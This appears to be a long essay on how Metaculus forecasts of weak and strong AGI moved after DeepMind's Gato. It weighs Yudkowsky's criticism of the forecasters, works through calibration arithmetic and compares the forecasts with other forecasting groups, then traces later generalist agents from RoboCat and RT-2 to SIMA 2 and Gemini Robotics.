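Johnston gave the clearest account of what Gato itself changed. When the community's date was 2042, Johnston's was 2034, and the news of Gato moved it to 2026. Johnston had mainly doubted whether and when anyone would try to combine language and game playing in a single system. If that combination never became an exciting area of research, AI might be able to pass each of the tests for years before a single system passed them all. Gato removed most of this doubt by combining the two, and how well it performed had little to do with Johnston's new date.

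This fits the wording of the weak question well. Carey had said that each of the four tasks was nearly solved on its own, yet only weeks earlier the median forecast had been 20 years away. That forecast is compatible with Carey's claim if forecasters expected a long delay before anyone built one system that could do all four. Some of them may also have thought the Turing test was harder than Carey did.

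The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will first be capable of passing all four tests, given a focused effort, in 2028, 2034 or 2044, each with a one-in-three chance. Someone then has to want to build the combined system. The forecaster thinks this will take either no time or 12 years, with equal odds whatever the capability date. If $C$ is the year the capability arrives and $W$ is the wait, the question resolves in year

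$$T = C + W$$

which gives six equally likely outcomes:

| Capability arrives | Resolves with no wait | Resolves after a 12-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2034 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 2044 | 2044 | 2056 |

In order, the outcomes are 2028, 2034, 2040, 2044, 2046 and 2056. Their median is 2042, the midpoint between the two middle dates, 2040 and 2044.

Then a laboratory publishes a system that both talks and plays games, and the forecaster concludes that there will be no wait. The possible dates are now 2028, 2034 and 2044, with a median of 2034. The forecast has moved eight years closer, but the forecaster's beliefs about when AI will be capable of passing the tests have not changed. The forecaster would have given 2034 as the date when a determined team could do it both before and after the news.

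A modest change of mind about other people's research plans is enough to bring the median date five years closer, even if the news doesn't rule out a 12-year wait. If the news only cuts the chance of that wait from one-half to one-quarter, the outcomes up to 2034 carry half of the probability and the next possible date is 2040. The median is the midpoint of those two dates, 2037.

Johnston also mentioned deferring somewhat to the community, whose median had fallen by about ten years between the 2042 figure and Gato's release. Some of the move from 2034 to 2026 may therefore have been a delayed response to what happened in April. Forecasts on the site are not independent when people defer in this way. When one group moves the median, people who defer to it follow, and their updates move it again.

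Anyone who had expected Gato's many tasks to interfere badly with each other should also have brought the capability date forward. But Gato was far from passing the tests. Its conversation was poor, and DeepMind had not shown it explaining its moves during a game, which is a sign of a truly unified system under the question's criteria. RTInsights thought it reasonable to expect Gato to do this within a few years, since it could already converse and play games separately.

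Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for moving in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that other researchers had already published. This criticism is fair for anyone who took Gato as a breakthrough in capability, but less fair for Johnston, who had doubted whether anyone would bother to combine the components. Publication of the components didn't resolve that doubt, although Flamingo, which combined images and text, was a hint of where laboratories were heading.

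The same reasoning may explain why the median on the strong question had almost returned to its April level by September. That question also requires a single system, but its tests are much harder, and forecasters expected AI to take many more years to pass them. Laboratories would have had plenty of time in those years to become interested in combining skills, with or without Gato. A forecaster who reasoned like Johnston would therefore have shortened the strong forecast by less than the weak one. The strong median was too unstable that summer to confirm this explanation, since it moved by seven years between its July low and September.

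## How much weight the Metaculus dates deserved

While the median date for weak AGI was still falling, people began to argue over whether forecasters should have seen the fall coming. On 18 April 2022, after the date had moved about five years closer, Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters on Twitter for updating in a direction they could have foreseen. He also wondered what they would predict if Metaculus asked them where the median would be in three years. By his account, the median fell by about as much again on 12 May, the day of Gato's release, and he wrote that the news had not changed his view. If he was right, the dates deserved little weight, because anyone could have improved them by moving them earlier.

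### Criticism without a forecast

Jotto999 answered on LessWrong on 20 May by comparing Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, says nobody can time one, and takes credit whenever the market drops. Jotto999 argued that a forecasting record needs enough predictions to rule out luck, written down in advance with probabilities, about events clear enough for everyone to agree on whether they happened. Yudkowsky had published no forecast on the question. He thought naming particular years was bad for clear thinking and had said only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

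That remark earns him some credit on the strong question, whose median was 2057 before it fell in April. The remark has little bearing on the weak question, which he was mocking, because forecasters had already put that date at 2042.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky in the comments under Jotto999's post. He argued that a person can believe their AGI forecasts are better than the crowd's without claiming a track record that proves it, and he believed this about his own forecasts. He still thought that outsiders should defer to Metaculus rather than to him or Yudkowsky. Jotto999 accepted part of the criticism and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. Another commenter argued that someone can have good qualitative reasons to expect change without being able to honestly turn them into a probability curve over years. Jotto999 replied that a very uncertain person should draw a wider curve.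 Jotto999 had the stronger argument, since even a very wide curve would have let others score Yudkowsky against the crowd.

Yudkowsky replied that his question about the next three years had implied a further fall, and that he deserved credit because one came within a month. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking. A commenter called artifex thought the prediction was too easy, and gave an 80% chance that the strong median would fall by five years at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years at some point. The median did both, rising from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022 and later falling back to March 2038.

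Yudkowsky made one AI forecast that others could score. He and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 contest, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's number twice as much as Christiano's. But both had thought the event unlikely, and one result in mathematics is weak evidence about who can predict when AGI will arrive.

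### When a forecast may drift

Yudkowsky's complaint starts from a sound principle. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a forecaster gives at time $t$ to AGI arriving by some fixed year, and let $I_t$ be everything they know at that point. A rational forecast then satisfies

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid I_t\,\right]$$

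so today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow. Anyone who expects to be at 70% next year, on average, already has reason to be at 70% now.

The rule constrains the average change, and the most likely change can still have a direction. Suppose a forecaster at 50% thinks there is a 60% chance that the next year's news will raise the figure to 60%, and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 35%. The average is

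$$0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.50$$

so the forecast obeys the rule even though it will probably rise.

Median dates are even less constrained. A forecaster might think that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each coming year, if it hasn't arrived already, and an even chance of arriving within 20 years. After a year without AGI, their median is still 20 years away, so the date has moved a year later. They knew in advance that it would move if AGI didn't arrive, and the small chance of AGI arriving that year balances the delay.

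By this reasoning, as long as an event hasn't happened, its median forecast date should often creep later, and it should jump earlier only in response to news. But a single drop doesn't show whether the forecasters could have anticipated the news. A well-calibrated crowd reacting to a real surprise can produce the same drop as a slow crowd catching up late. To distinguish the two, one would need to check across many forecasts whether a move in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction.

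The weak question's median had not previously moved steadily closer to the present. It was 2032 in November 2020, 2036 in February 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), and 2047 in October 2021. A forecaster extrapolating the trend then would have moved the date later still. Zack M. Davis suggested in the comments under Jotto999's post that Yudkowsky's "6 years earlier" referred to 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top Go player and convinced him that deep learning worked. Others may have been slow to learn that, but their forecasts did not move in only one direction, which would have been a sign of it.

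A stronger complaint is that the medians moved too much. Under the same rule, successive changes in a probability are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, on average, to a fixed total by the time the question is settled:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0) \le 0.25$$

The median forecast for strong AGI moved from 2036 to 2043 in the summer of 2022, which allows a rough test of whether the forecasts moved too much. If the community's curve kept roughly the shape it had in April, the probability of strong AGI by mid-2036 fell from 50% to about 35% in two months. The square of that change is 0.0225. Over the whole life of a question, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect squared changes to add up to at most 0.25, so this swing alone was almost a tenth of the maximum. One such swing is weak evidence of excess movement, but 11 would add up to about the maximum.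 Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily, which makes excess movement of this kind likely.

### A crowd smaller than it looked

The number of people on a question exaggerates how much independent judgement went into it. Johnston was probably not the only forecaster who deferred partly to the community, and many of them read the same papers and forums. If $N$ forecasters make errors of similar size, and any two of their errors have correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

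$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With the 354 people on the weak question in April 2022 and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody measured the real correlation, but even 0.1 would leave fewer than ten.

Metaculus also had little evidence about its own accuracy at this range. Of the 1,710 resolved yes-or-no questions in one tally, only 57 had a forecast from three years before resolution, and only eight had one from five years before. The three-year forecasts were much better than guessing, but that is limited evidence of accuracy for forecasts made 20 years ahead about a technology nobody has built.

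The medians also fit together badly. In April 2022, 13 years separated the weak date from the strong one. A gap is reasonable, because the strong question's tests are much harder. But Metaculus also has a question about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. In late October 2025, its median was 32.8 months, and the weak median on Anthony's question was October 2027. Together they put superintelligence in mid-2030, almost three years before the June 2033 median for strong AGI, even though an AI far beyond human ability should be able to pass a set of tests that people can pass.

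The comparison isn't exact. Medians don't simply add, because a few very long waits can push the median of the total later, and only 332 people had forecast the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for strong AGI. But the mismatch makes it doubtful that everybody was forecasting the written criteria. Some may have treated the weak question as four specific tests and the strong question as AGI in general, and others may have used their own idea of AGI for both. A median mixes these answers, so nobody can tell from it how many people gave each.

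### What other forecasters thought in 2022

The closest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants included 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions in earlier tournaments. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests much like those in the strong Metaculus question, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The superforecasters' median was about 2060. The Metaculus forecast for the strong question was 2043 that September, 17 years earlier. Because the two questions were so similar, much of the difference must come from who was forecasting.

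Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong competitive records, was much closer to Metaculus. In January 2023, several of its members put the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving at about 2041. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who had access to experts. This definition lacks the strong question's robotics test but sets a demanding standard for conversation. The team's members had chosen to spend time on AI risk, which may have made them better informed or more inclined to expect AGI soon.

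AI researchers gave later dates. The *Timeline of AI timelines* records a 2022 survey in which their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was about 2059, eight years sooner than in a 2016 survey. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more than either Metaculus question requires. The researchers' 2059 and the superforecasters' 2060 therefore support each other less than they seem to, because a group that gave 2059 for machines better at everything should have given an earlier date for the XPT's tests.

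Forecasters with excellent records disagreed by about two decades on fairly similar questions. Anyone using the Metaculus date in 2022 should have treated it as one plausible estimate and paid more attention to its wide range than to its midpoint.

Later results give some reason to discount the slowest group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers did better but also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about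 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These are short-range forecasts, mostly about test scores and revenue, and not about AGI itself. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by then. The pattern also doesn't justify believing whoever gives the earliest date. Of the five prominent public predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, four failed, and all four were too optimistic about AI. One of them was Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

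### The medians from 2023 to 2026

The weak median kept falling after the summer of 2022, then moved later for more than three years.

| Reading | Weak AGI median | Years away | Strong AGI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | almost 3 | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 | | Anthony |
| February 2025 | | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | | Anthony |
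| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2.1 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

From December 2024 to June 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI stayed about two years away. If a forecaster thinks weak AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives, their median will also stay a fixed distance away. With a two-year median, they would give a probability of $2^{-1.5/2} \approx 0.59$ that the question would still be open after 18 months. The date was therefore more likely than not to slip, even if the forecasts were sound.

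In April 2022, Yudkowsky asked where the forecast would stand in three years. The readings nearest to April 2025 are about six years earlier than in April 2022 for weak AGI and 15 years earlier for strong AGI. He was right about the direction of both. That counts for more than artifex allowed, because the medians were still lower after three years and had not just dipped temporarily. But this was a single correct guess between earlier and later, and the weak AGI date moved later for most of the following year.

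The disagreement between Metaculus and expert panels has lasted too. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median of 2050 in June 2026. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The strong Metaculus median that month was 2033. LEAP's definition sets a higher standard for expertise than Metaculus's but requires no robot, so the definitions explain only part of the 17-year difference. Todd, a member of the panel, found that most of its forecasts for mathematics and coding tests had been much too low, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

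### Why the weak question is still open

The weak question had not resolved at the latest reading, in the second half of 2026, more than four years after Ryan Carey called its four tests nearly solved. About 1,800 forecasters still expected it to take another year or so.

The most likely obstacle is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game. To meet the Metaculus criterion, a system must learn it in less than 100 hours of play, using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. In March 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, shared a list of the criteria that language models had arguably met. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the list named GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 for the SAT, leaving only the Atari game unmet.

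The list doesn't show that the other three tests are settled, because it relies on three different models and the question requires one system to pass every test. A very capable system could also fail the SAT test or the Turing test on a technicality. A model trained on much of the web could easily break the limit on SAT exams in its training data without its developer noticing. In the Turing test, a judge can unmask many commercial chatbots, however well they converse, by asking for something their rules forbid.

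In 2022 Johnston had worried about another kind of delay, where AI could pass the tests but nobody built a single system that did. After Gato, Johnston no longer saw much chance that the required abilities would be "substantially overshot" before someone built one. Todd notes that AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, yet the Metaculus question was still open at the latest reading. Perhaps current models can't learn the game in 100 hours, or perhaps no lab has cared enough to demonstrate it under the question's rules. If labs simply haven't cared enough, Johnston's original doubt was justified and Gato was a poor reason to drop it.

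### The dates of May 2022 in hindsight

The median of January 2027 that followed Gato is within eight months of the most recent median. The June 2022 median of January 2029 is 16 months away from it, and the 2042 date from before the April fall is about 15 years away. On the strong question, even the earliest known median of 2022, June 2036, was more than five years later than the most recent one.

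Agreement with a later forecast doesn't show that an earlier one was right, particularly when both come from the same site and share its faults. The question itself won't soon show whether the post-Gato forecast was right either. That forecast gave a 50% chance that the question would still be open in January 2027, so that outcome would not prove the forecast wrong. The broad move towards earlier dates still looks justified, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and a reader who kept to 2042 would have been less prepared for it.

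The precise dates deserved much less trust. In about ten weeks, the median date for weak AGI went from 2042 to 2032, then to 2027, and back to 2029, and the last two moves followed the release of one paper. Gato contributed to the fall most clearly by persuading forecasters like Johnston that somebody would soon build the combined system. Judging by the fact that the question is still open, that part of the forecast has held up worst.

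## What became of plans for a larger Gato

In July 2022, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a larger Gato was already on its way. He called Gato the company's most general agent so far and "just the beginning". He said it could be "scaled up massively more than we've done so far" and that DeepMind was in the middle of doing that. Gwern, who posted this part of YouTube's automatic transcript on Reddit, found no mention of Gato elsewhere in the transcript. Hassabis gave no size or date, and it is unclear from his remarks whether a larger Gato was already in training or still in preparation.

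A few weeks later, Oriol Vinyals, a research director at DeepMind, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Gato was weaker than the specialist agents it had learned from, and that the team had not quite seen its text training help it play Atari. He thought this benefit might emerge with scale, but he also wanted to change how Gato represented actions. It used arbitrary numbers, but if "up" in an Atari game were the word "up" instead, the network could draw on what it had learned from language.

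Vinyals also said it was a big question for the field whether to train such agents from scratch or build on an existing model. Gato had started from random weights. The Flamingo team had frozen the 70 billion parameters of the language model Chinchilla and added about 10 billion more to handle images.

Most later agents followed Flamingo's example, and there is no clear public record of a larger Gato. When Google DeepMind reviewed earlier generalist agents in a 2025 paper, it cited the original Gato but no larger version. This omission is weak evidence about what happened inside the company. DeepMind may have trained a larger Gato without publishing it, or moved the staff and computers to other projects before finishing, and neither would mean that the larger model had performed badly.

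### Predictions about size and structure

On LessWrong, a reader asked in May 2022 what Gato could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger and its data grew by the same factor in both amount and diversity. This is a much bigger step than enlarging the network alone. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by $k$ multiplies the training computation by $k^2$:

$$C_k \approx 6\,(kN)(kD) = k^2\,C_1$$

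where $C_1$ is the computation that Gato itself used. If ten times the diversity means ten times as many tasks, the proposals look like this:

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Tasks | Final run at Gato's rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 1.18 billion | 0.52 trillion | 604 | $49,000 |
| 10-fold | 11.8 billion | 5.2 trillion | about 6,000 | $4.9 million |
| 100-fold | 118 billion | 52 trillion | about 60,000 | $490 million |
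| 1,000-fold | 1.18 trillion | 520 trillion | about 600,000 | $49 billion |

One commenter gave a 95% probability that nobody would build the 100-fold version and a 99.9% probability that nobody would build the 1,000-fold one. The commenter thought the training data would be too hard to produce, so developers would need a method that got its data another way. Teaching an agent to do AI research, for instance, would require many researchers to record their work in great detail. The commenter doubted that even a 10-fold Gato would appear, but was 80% confident that, if built, it would no longer be bad at its tasks.

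Kokotajlo guessed that scaling Gato up 10-fold or even 100-fold probably wouldn't be enough for AGI, and his median estimate was about 1,000-fold. He had in mind an agent that was trained on tasks long enough for it to learn AI research and that could then improve AI further. He stressed that he was very unsure.

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, expected instead to see separate networks that each did one thing and used one another as tools, which he thought would be far more useful economically. He did believe that the algorithms of 2020 could produce AI with a transformative effect on the world, given enough computing power, good data and engineering. But he saw little value in putting many tasks into one network if it became worse at most of them and gained no new ability.

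He said he would be interested in new abilities, for example a robot that could follow an arrow someone drew on a picture to show it what to do. He also expected the best structure to change over time. Systems made of several parts would handle the hardest tasks first. As data and computing power grew, single networks would take over those tasks, while people found harder ones for the multi-part systems.

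### Agents that kept Gato's approach

Google researchers published *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) less than three weeks after Gato. They trained one transformer from scratch on recordings of 41 Atari games. It had 200 million parameters, about a sixth as many as Gato, yet its typical score across the games was 126% of the human level.

The Gato team had thrown away weak episodes, but Lee and colleagues kept them. Their network learned to predict both the next action and the score that would follow, and at test time they steered it towards high scores. It could therefore learn from poor play without copying it. Training on the 41 games also helped the network learn five games that Lee and colleagues had held back, and larger networks did better on those too.

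This is better evidence for broad training within Atari than Gato's one test on Boxing. It doesn't show whether adding data from mazes, captions or robot arms would have helped, because the network was trained on none of them.

DeepMind's most direct successor to Gato was RoboCat, which Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues presented in *RoboCat* (2023). It used Gato's architecture, and its main version also had 1.18 billion parameters. The team dropped the games, captions and conversation and trained it on robot arms alone. They trained it from scratch, except for an image-processing component that they had trained beforehand.

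RoboCat's main advance was that it generated some of its own training data. People recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and the team fine-tuned a copy of RoboCat on them. The copy then practised the task about 10,000 times on its own, and the team added the recordings to the training data for the next version. An early version succeeded 36% of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. A later version, trained on more varied data, succeeded more than twice as often on the same tasks.

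RoboCat therefore improved through greater variety within one domain, while its size stayed fixed. DeepMind still found Gato's design useful a year later, but RoboCat's results don't show what a larger network or a wider mix of domains would have added.

### Agents that started from language models

A month after RoboCat, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach with *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a robot controller built from models that had already learned from images and text on the web. The team fine-tuned these models to output robot movements as short strings of numbers, much as they would output a sentence, while continuing to train them on web data. Such a model is called a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

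The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, almost 47 times as many as Gato. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. The team also trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on the robot data, but it did so poorly that they didn't try this with the larger one. This is the most direct comparison between starting from scratch and starting from a pretrained network, though a much larger set of robot recordings might have helped the untrained network more than the pretrained one.

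*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) returned to a range of tasks similar to Gato's. Its Generalist Embodied Agent handled robot manipulation, video games, navigation and the control of software on a screen. It too began as a pretrained vision-language model, which Szot and colleagues then trained on recordings and through practice in simulators. They found that data from other domains and the practice in simulators were both important to the agent's performance, so combining domains can help an agent once it has a good starting point.

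Google DeepMind's game-playing agents changed in the same way between versions. The original SIMA, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in 3D games. It had a pretrained component for images, but it learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay data. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller general-purpose models. The new agent takes the screen as input and writes text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. This design is close to what Vinyals suggested in 2022.

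SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games both had trained on and came close to experienced human players. Pretraining can't explain all of the improvement, because the team also added reinforcement learning and another training game. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, which lowered the human scores somewhat. SIMA 2 was still clearly worse than people at combat and gathering resources.

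The team tested generalization on games absent from SIMA 2's gameplay training, including the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a set of 50 *Minecraft* tasks. SIMA 2 could carry out tasks in both, and also in realistic worlds that another Google model, Genie 3, generated during play. Sourbut's objection to Gato's held-out tasks still partly applies, since *ASKA* involves gathering, crafting and building, as several of the training games do. But the screens, menus and rules were new, which makes this a harder test than a new level of a familiar game.

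Robotics models followed the same path. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one model now controlled a humanoid's whole body, though its dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its successor as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity and reliability.

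| System | Year | Starting point | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 2022 | From scratch | Games, simulations, a robot arm |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 2022 | From scratch | Atari games |
| RoboCat | 2023 | From scratch, except for image processing | Robot arms |
| RT-2 | 2023 | Vision-language model | A mobile robot with an arm |
| Generalist Embodied Agent | 2024 | Vision-language model | Robots, games, software |
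| SIMA 2 | 2025 | Gemini Flash-Lite | 3D games |
| Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 | 2026 | Gemini | Robots, including humanoids |

### Why language came first

Gato's team trained Gato on language, vision and action together from the start. Later teams trained a model on text and images first and added action at the end, mainly because of the data available. The web already held text describing an enormous range of tasks, but recordings of actions were scarce, and someone had to produce them one environment at a time.

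SIMA 2 shows how much work it takes to prepare such data. Google paid people to play the games and describe what they had done. It also had one person give live instructions while another played, so that each instruction came before the action it caused. The team then removed poor recordings and cut the rest into short pieces with one instruction each.

Pretraining reduces the amount of such data that an agent needs. Suppose an agent should be able to do 50 things, such as fetching or chopping, to any of 1,000 kinds of object. That makes

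$$50 \times 1{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

combinations. An agent that starts from scratch has to learn from its recordings what all the objects look like and what people call them. A pretrained model already knows most of this, so the recordings mainly have to teach it the 50 actions. In practice the division is less neat, because chopping a tree and chopping a carrot require different movements.

SIMA 2 shows the same benefit in following instructions of kinds that SIMA 1 would have needed training examples to follow. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red house. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data were only in English. It also interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree.

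Shah had suggested in 2022 that simulated environments teach agents little that carries over because they vary too little. If a game always draws its enemies in the same place, a network can succeed by reacting to a few pixels. It has to learn to recognize enemies only if the surroundings vary enough to make such shortcuts fail. Photographs and text from the real world vary in many connected ways, while programmers usually randomize only a few things in a simulation. As evidence, he cited research on the video game CoinRun that found understandable visual features only for the parts of the game that varied.

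Some direct evidence suggests that mixed training becomes more helpful as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on two kinds of data with separate models, each trained on the same amount of one kind. In small models the two kinds of data often competed, and the mixed model did worse. The researchers predicted the size at which this effect would reverse for speech and text, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that beat the separate ones. Vinyals had thought such a benefit might emerge in a larger Gato, but the experiment included no action data.

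Robot models built on language models still need action data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. Gato was trained on about 15,700 real-robot episodes, which would total about 87 hours if each lasted 20 seconds, the limit in its stacking tests. Training on some tasks can also still interfere with others. The SIMA team had to mix Gemini's original training data with the gameplay data to preserve the model's conversation and reasoning abilities.

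The change of order made good use of the existing data, but it isn't evidence that Gato's approach would have failed at a much larger scale. Nobody is known to have trained an agent from scratch on anything close to 60,000 varied control tasks.

### One network or several

The later systems combine more abilities in one network than Shah's remark about separate networks suggested. In SIMA 2, language, vision and action share a single stream of tokens, and the same model talks to the player and presses the keys. This has produced the kind of new ability that Shah said would interest him, although his example involved a robot. A user can draw on the game's image to point out a place, a path or an object. In one case, SIMA 2 was given a sketch of a tree and told to find such an object and interact with it appropriately, and it chopped down a tree.

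Yet developers also use several networks together. SIMA 2 can learn new skills in an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations because one Gemini model proposes tasks and another scores its attempts. In robotics, Google released a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on the same day as Gemini Robotics 2. Hansen and Xu (2026) present it in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* as a model for understanding video, directing tools and coordinating several robots.

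A humanoid experiment from the same month shows why a division of labour can be practical. In *CLIFT* (2026), a version of Gemini Robotics chooses target positions for the arms and hands, and a speed and direction for the legs. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The first network plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. At Gato's rate of 20 steps a second, that would cover

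$$1.6 \times 20 = 32$$

steps, so a large model can take much longer over each decision than Gato could. The speed limit that kept Gato small had been a serious problem for bigger models. The largest RT-2 could choose only one to three actions a second.

Gemini Robotics 2, by contrast, uses one model to control the entire humanoid. *CLIFT* and Gemini Robotics 2 appeared within weeks of each other, and together they fit Shah's longer account better than his short one. Single networks now do work that used to require several parts, but developers still combine networks for harder jobs.

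The most striking recent game result also relied on tools. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Raileanu, 2026) describes four copies of a general-purpose Gemini model whose only goal was to defeat the game's final dragon. They controlled their players by writing programs that used a standard software library, and they divided the work through the game's chat and a shared memory. Nobody gave them roles or wrote game logic for them. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

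Gato would have had to learn such a game from recordings of somebody playing it. The Gemini agents instead wrote code and left the individual movements to software. They played on Easy difficulty and controlled the game through the library, rather than with a mouse and keyboard as SIMA 2 does. But the run required a coherent plan across thousands of dependent steps, which would not have fit in Gato's context window of 1,024 tokens.

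### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction from 2022 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind was in the middle of scaling Gato up (Hassabis) | Undecidable | No public account of the work |
| Nobody would build a 100-fold or 1,000-fold Gato the same way (LessWrong commenter) | Right, as far as is publicly known | Developers started from web-trained models instead |
| A 10-fold Gato would not be bad at its tasks (same commenter) | Undecidable | No known model fits the description |
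| A 1,000-fold Gato might be enough for AGI (Kokotajlo) | Undecidable | Nobody is known to have built one |
| Separate networks would use one another as tools (Shah) | Partly right | Common in robotics, but single networks now combine language, vision and action |

The commenter who bet against a 100-fold Gato deserves the most credit for getting both the outcome and the reason right, since developers did get much of their training data in a different way. The prediction was about scaling Gato's own method, with data and diversity growing together. Google doesn't publish the size of its Gemini models, so the newest agents may have over 100 times Gato's parameters, but they don't contradict the prediction because fine-tuning a language model on gameplay is a different method. An unpublished model could still prove the commenter wrong.

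Kokotajlo was estimating what a particular kind of agent would do after training on 1,000 times the data and diversity, so a large language model can't substitute for the larger Gato in scoring his guess. If language models reach AGI first, that won't show whether his agent would have reached it, or at what size.

Vinyals hoped that within five to ten years, people would be able to teach an already trained network to play the strategy game StarCraft by talking to it, showing it examples and giving it the game's Wikipedia page. That forecast comes due between 2027 and 2032. The *Minecraft* agents are a substantial step toward that goal because a general-purpose model learned to win a complicated game without any human-written strategy. StarCraft would be a harder test of speed, because the opponent keeps playing while the model writes and debugs its next program.

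## Whether later language models proved the scale argument right

No larger Gato ever appeared in public, so the best evidence on the scale argument comes from language models, which led the field after 2022. In November 2026 a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Progress like this has supported some of the claims in de Freitas's thread more than others. He implied that AGI needed no new paradigm, that size, data and computing power would drive progress, that large networks needed no special machinery for symbols, and that Gato was on the road to AGI.

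### The road through Gato

The claim about Gato's place on the path to artificial general intelligence has held up worst. About two weeks after Gato's release, Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, hoped that DeepMind would scale it up into a "Gato2" that could control robots, write code, chat, make pictures, fill in web forms and play games. Gwern was unsure how well it would generalize. A network with so many tasks to master has to memorize a great deal before general skills become useful, much as a language model learns many facts before it learns to reason, because learning facts reduces its loss faster.

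In a later note, Gwern wrote that ChatGPT's success had ended the Gato research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, and had it concentrate on a competing language model, Gemini. Gwern is an outsider, but if this account is right, DeepMind dropped Gato for commercial reasons rather than because a larger version had failed. General-purpose language models, which learn language before action, have since gained most of the abilities on Gwern's list.

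### What developers added after pretraining

Developers still pretrain a language model by teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, but they now do much more afterwards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model draw on that knowledge, and the software around the model, called a *harness*, lets the model apply it.

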